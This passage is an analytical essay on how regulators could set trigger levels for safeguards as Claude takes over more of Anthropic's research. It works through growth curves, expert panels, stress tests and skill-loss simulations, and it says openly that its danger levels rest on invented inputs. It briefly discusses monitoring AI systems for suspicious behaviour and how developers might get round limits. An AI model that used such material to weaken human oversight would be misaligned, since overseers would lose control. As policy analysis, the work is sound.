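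The oversight figures may be a better guide to human influence than the first row. People looked at about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and automatic review handled the rest. That may be an efficient use of their time, but it makes human oversight depend on whether automatic review picks the right cases.

### The share of research that Claude leads

The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses an Epoch AI scale running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and Anthropic reported no work at AL5.

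Anthropic reports the index itself, and its own models rated the work using internal messages and documents. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A newer model might rate the same task differently from an older one, so a change of rater could look like a change in the work. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and a high figure may impress investors, while a low one may reassure regulators.

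Later evidence concerns the speed of progress rather than the share of work. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

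Most of that help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, so the share of work that Claude leads may understate how much Anthropic would lose without Claude. AI was less than a collaborator in under 10% of the work, which is where staff still regularly practise doing most of the job themselves.

### How lead time changes the trigger level

Suppose a regulator wants a safeguard in place by the time Claude leads half of the research. Half is arbitrary, since nothing is known to go wrong at that point. The calculation below illustrates how lead time affects a trigger and is not a forecast.

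New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near 100%. On such a curve, the odds (the share AI leads divided by the share it does not) grow by the same factor every month. If February's share was exactly 1%, the odds rose from 1/99 to 26/74 in six months, a factor of about 1.81 a month. At that rate, the share passes 50% a little under two months after August.

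A safeguard that takes L months to build has to start L months earlier, when the share was:

Trigger level = 1 / (1 + 1.81^L)

With twelve months to build, the trigger level is about 0.08%, or one task in 1,200, and the regulator should have acted around October 2025. The index cannot reliably measure a share that small. If Claude wrongly rated one task in a hundred as AI-led, the index would read about 1% even if the true share was 0.08% or zero. A trigger at 0.08% would therefore have fired as soon as anyone calculated the index, regardless of the true share.

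Slower growth makes the problem easier. The table keeps August's 26% and changes how fast the logarithm of the odds grows:

| | Growth as from February to August | Half as fast | A quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from August until the share passes 50% | 1.8 months | 3.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Trigger level with 3 months to build | 14.5% | 29% | 39% |
| Trigger level with 6 months to build | 2.8% | 14.5% | 29% |
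| Trigger level with 12 months to build | 0.08% | 2.8% | 14.5% |

Halving the growth rate changes the trigger level as much as halving the time needed to build the safeguard. Moving the deadline changes it less. If the safeguard only had to be ready when Claude led 90% of the work, the twelve-month trigger at the original growth rate would still be only 0.7%.

Two readings cannot show whether growth is logistic, because a logistic curve can fit any two rising values exactly. A straight line through the same readings reaches 50% almost six months after August, compared with two months for the logistic curve, but it puts the twelve-month trigger at zero. February's true value was also below 1%, and if it was 0.5%, the logistic trigger falls to 0.02%.

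Others expect slower growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. If that means Claude does half the work by June 2027, growth must slow sharply after August. Work on a safeguard that takes twelve months to build would then have had to start in June 2026, when the share was about 10% on the logistic curve. The index can measure that level, but Anthropic did not publish the index until September.

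### Policies already tied to an indicator

Anthropic's safety policy has one way around late indicators. Its threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, applies if the company either observes or expects the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a chatbot, traces how Anthropic came to use expectation.

In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

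The measurements had been very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By October, the estimate based on benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A company would have acted if it compared the upper end of that interval with the threshold, but not if it used its best estimate.

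Acting on a forecast gains time, but outsiders need to see the forecast to check the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but Anthropic could still show them to a regulator.

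The planned response includes recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and further research on security. These measures are mostly meant to keep the work visible to people, so they suit the danger. But the threshold measures how fast models improve, and a company could lose the ability to work without AI whether they improve quickly or slowly.

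Triggers tied to employment are older and can be based on past recessions. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. She chose that level by checking it against American recessions since the 1970s. Unemployment reached it in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed.

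Sahm designed her rule for sudden job losses, and it would miss a slow decline. If AI raised unemployment by 0.03 points every month, unemployment would rise by 0.36 points a year and the trigger would never fire, even after ten years had added 3.6 points. People who gave up looking for work would not count as unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest policies aimed more directly at the slow decline, including progressive taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI's autonomy in some fields, but they do not propose a trigger level for any of them.

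### Setting the level by expert judgement

The analyst would ask experts about an observable event: if AI became unavailable tomorrow, what is the probability that staff could not resume the essential research and safety checks within 30 days? The experts would answer this for several values of the index. If they were asked instead at what share Claude's role becomes dangerous, each would have a different danger in mind, and their answers would not be comparable.

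Anthropic's engineers know the work best, but they should not be the only ones on the panel. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff in informal polls estimated the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress roughly doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The panel should therefore include outside evaluators with access to the company, and people from other industries who have had to run automated systems by hand. Past outages could supply the seed questions for scoring panel members.

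Suppose the weighted answers are these:

| Share of research that AI leads | Probability that staff could not resume within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 26% | 6% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 40% |

With the earlier losses of 0.8 for a missed crisis and 0.2 for a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability reaches 20%. If the probability rises in a straight line between the experts' answers, this happens at a share of 44%. With losses of 0.95 and 0.05, the regulator should act at 5%, which corresponds to a share of 22%. The regulator has to supply these losses itself, since the experts supply only the probabilities.

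Even if the experts were perfectly calibrated, four out of five alarms at a probability of 20% would be false. Each would put the developer under unnecessary restrictions for a period, which is acceptable under the rule because a missed crisis counts as four times as bad as a false alarm. The regulator might not find out for years if the experts were badly calibrated, since few companies will ever lose their AI systems for a month.

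### Setting it by reverse stress test

For a reverse stress test, the regulator could define failure as staff being unable to take the work back in time, and look for the share at which this happens. Suppose a laboratory has 1,200 essential tasks and 200 staff, and each person could take over two AI-led tasks within 30 days on top of their present work:

Highest recoverable share = (staff × tasks each can take back in time) / essential tasks

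Together the staff could take back 400 tasks, so the laboratory fails the test once AI leads more than a third of all its tasks. Suppose that a few years later the laboratory has only 150 staff, who are out of practice and could each take back one task. The highest recoverable share falls to 12.5%, so an AI share of 26%, which would have been safe earlier, is now far above the limit.

A regulator would therefore do better to track how many tasks people can take back, with the index as a second input. It would also have to test whether people can both do the work and check it. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Staff who cannot keep up with checking AI's work while the system is running may find it even harder to take over work that nobody has checked.

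If the second laboratory wanted to keep AI in charge of 26% of its tasks, it would need 312 people who could each take back one task, 162 more than it has. If the outage never came, the false alarm would have cost the laboratory the salaries of these extra people, less the value of any useful work they did. The laboratory could reduce this cost by having its existing staff keep practicing the tasks.

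### Setting it by simulation

To tune a trigger as Wade did for whales, an analyst would need a model of how people lose and regain the ability to work without AI. A very simple one has two rates. In each month, people lose a fraction d of their skill in the work that AI leads, and training restores a fraction r of whatever skill is missing:

Monthly change in skill = r × (100 − skill) − d × share × skill

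Skill starts at 100 and settles where the two terms are equal. If the regulator defines failure as skill below 50, the highest safe share is r / d. If training restores 2% a month (r) and disuse removes 5% (d), that share is 40%. If disuse removes 10%, it is 20%. If disuse removes only 2%, skill never falls below 50, even when AI leads everything.

The model also shows how long people have to respond. With the first pair of rates, skill would take about 17 months to halve even if AI took over all the work at once. A regulator that needs six months to respond could wait until AI's share of the work reached 40%. The earlier calculation gave much lower triggers because it assumed the harm began as soon as the share reached the danger level. If disuse removed 10% of skill a month, skill would halve in less than eight months, and the regulator would have little margin.

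Nobody knows these rates for AI research, though a company could estimate them by repeatedly testing staff who had stopped doing a task. The rest of the model would be harder to build, because an analyst would have to know how strongly competition pushes companies to hand over more work, how quickly restrictions take effect, and how a loss of influence in one institution weakens others. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the direction of these effects but do not estimate their size. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the process as non-linear and involving many AI systems, so a small error in one rate could grow into a large error in the result.

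The analyst could at least test the trigger against bad data. If the index might show only half the true share, a limit of 40% has to drop to 20%. A company whose index was accurate would then give up AI leadership of a fifth of its work while the limit applied. The analyst can use simulation to estimate this loss before the rule takes effect, but the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed rates.

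### Setting a default

A precautionary default would limit AI to leading, say, 10% of the work in any area until the developer showed that people could resume control there. On the logistic curve, Anthropic as a whole would have reached that limit around June 2026. The developer could lift the limit by passing unannounced drills in which staff ran the area for two weeks without AI.

The regulator can apply the default without forecasting when the share will reach 50%, and the burden of proof falls on the company that knows the work. The regulator still has to choose the starting limit and decide how much proof is enough. To show with 95% confidence that staff would fail fewer than one drill in ten, a developer would need 29 successes in a row, by the same formula that applies to quiet years. At four drills a year in one area, that would take more than seven years. Running drills in 29 areas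 at once would be faster, but the results would not be independent if the same people helped in several areas.

The default restricts every developer from the first day, whether or not its staff have lost any skill, so a false alarm begins immediately. Four two-week drills leave the area without AI for eight weeks, or about 15% of the year. The drills would also slow safety research unless the regulator exempted it, and an exemption would leave out some of the work that people most need to be able to resume.

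Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices. A developer could split an AI-led task into smaller ones and have a person formally approve each. Passing the drills would also show only that one company's staff could take back their own work. A comparable drill at the tax authority would require officials to draft a change to the tax code and estimate its cost without the system. Passing it would be little reassurance if parliament no longer had the power to order the change.

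### The levels side by side

The expert panel and the reverse stress test each produce a share at which people lose the ability to take over. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the trigger has to come earlier on the curve:

| Source of the danger level | Danger level | Trigger, growth as from February to August | Trigger, growth half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | 44% | 2.2% | 12% |
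| Reverse stress test, 200 practised staff | 33% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Reverse stress test, 150 staff out of practice | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% |

All the danger levels come from invented inputs, but the table still shows that the triggers depend heavily on the growth rate. Halving that rate raises each trigger more than fivefold, which is a bigger change than switching from the reverse stress test with practised staff to the expert panel. By August, the share had passed every trigger in the table.

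A regulator has little control over how fast the share grows but can shorten the lead time by requiring developers to build safeguards before any trigger fires. If Anthropic had the safeguard ready and needed only one month to switch it on, the trigger based on expert judgement would rise from 2.2% to 30% at the faster growth rate. The index could measure a share of 30%, and August's reading was still below that.
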